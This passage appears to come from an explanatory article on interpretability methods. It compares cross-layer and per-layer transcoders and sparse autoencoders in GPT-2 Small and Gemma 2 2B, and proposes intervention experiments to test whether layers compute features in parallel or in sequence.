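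They also looked for this tendency in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs the contribution grew steadily with depth.

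The results of the two methods differed most clearly on a sentence in the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders contained late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and shifted the predictions in an invented licence towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

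One commenter thought this showed only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss encourages such omissions. They acknowledged that they did not know the model's true circuit, and that the per-layer transcoders could have added steps the model does not take. The new prompts and the interventions make this unlikely for the verb features, but they do not show how often cross-layer transcoders skip steps.

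Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness more broadly by changing features and comparing the effects in the original model with those predicted by their transcoder-based version. One layer after the change, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but had slightly worse faithfulness.

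### What single-layer SAEs leave out

If layers share the computation of a feature, the unfinished parts might end up in the reconstruction error of a single-layer SAE. One project examined this in Gemma 2 2B using the open Gemma Scope SAEs. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer noun.

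The researchers traced which SAE features and reconstruction errors affected the choice. At the last word, "hate", the error in layer 17 had the largest effect. It strongly influenced a feature for plural subjects in layer 18, and after that layer the effect of the errors dropped sharply. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE features in the later middle layers fully recovered it.

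This pattern would make sense if the errors contained parts of features that several layers were still computing. Once the feature for plural subjects was complete, the SAE could represent it and the errors would no longer matter. But the same pattern would appear if layer 17 contained an ordinary feature that the SAE had failed to learn and layer 18 used it as input. It could also appear if the plural-subject feature was already present in layer 17 but too weak for the SAE to detect. The researchers also suggested that the errors might contain logical combinations of simpler features, but their experiments on this were inconclusive.

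They planned to train a crosscoder to see whether its features could account for the errors, but got stuck during training and published a proposal for a small experiment instead. Even a successful crosscoder would not have shown whether the layers worked in parallel or one after the other, since it could merge an early and a late version of a feature in either case.

### Cutting the link

A decisive test would take a candidate feature, preferably one that the transcoder writes to several MLP outputs, and intervene in the original model. Two interventions are enough to distinguish whether layer 6 only passes the feature on, builds on layer 5's contribution, or works in parallel with layer 5. The first removes layer 6's contribution. If the feature stays at full strength, the residual stream carried it forward. If the feature weakens, the second intervention restores that contribution but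 prevents layer 6 from reading what layer 5 contributed. The feature then weakens again if the layers built it in steps, but not if they computed it in parallel.

The main intervention that Ameisen and colleagues used cannot distinguish sequential computation from parallel computation. When they change a feature over a range of layers, they keep the MLP outputs in that range from reacting to the change. This avoids counting an effect twice, but it also hides whether, for example, layer 6 depended on layer 5. A test for that dependence has to recompute layer 6 without layer 5's contribution, while still passing layer 5's output to the later layers.

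The experiment also needs a way to identify a layer's contribution without assuming whether the layers work in parallel or in sequence. Suppose layer 5 writes an intermediate result in one direction and layer 6 turns it into the finished feature in another, as in the hand-built network. Removing only what layer 5 writes along the finished feature's direction would leave the intermediate result in place, and the computation would wrongly look parallel. Different directions do not prove that there are two steps, because the directions of crosscoder features drift between layers. A cautious experiment would first cut everything that layer 6 reads from layer 5. If the feature survived, the two layers would be working in parallel. If it did not, narrower cuts would have to show whether the missing information was a step towards this feature or something unrelated.

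The feature's strength should be measured independently of the transcoder, for example by the feature's effect on later layers or on the model's answer. Otherwise, the transcoder could read the feature from the residual stream before layer 5 and assign it full strength whatever happened afterwards.

A parallel result for one feature would still not establish superposition, which also requires more features than neurons. Two layers with 3,072 neurons each would need more than 6,144 distinct features that pass the test, too many to check one by one. It would be more realistic to start with a small trained model whose features are known in advance, where researchers could also check whether crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders give the right answer.
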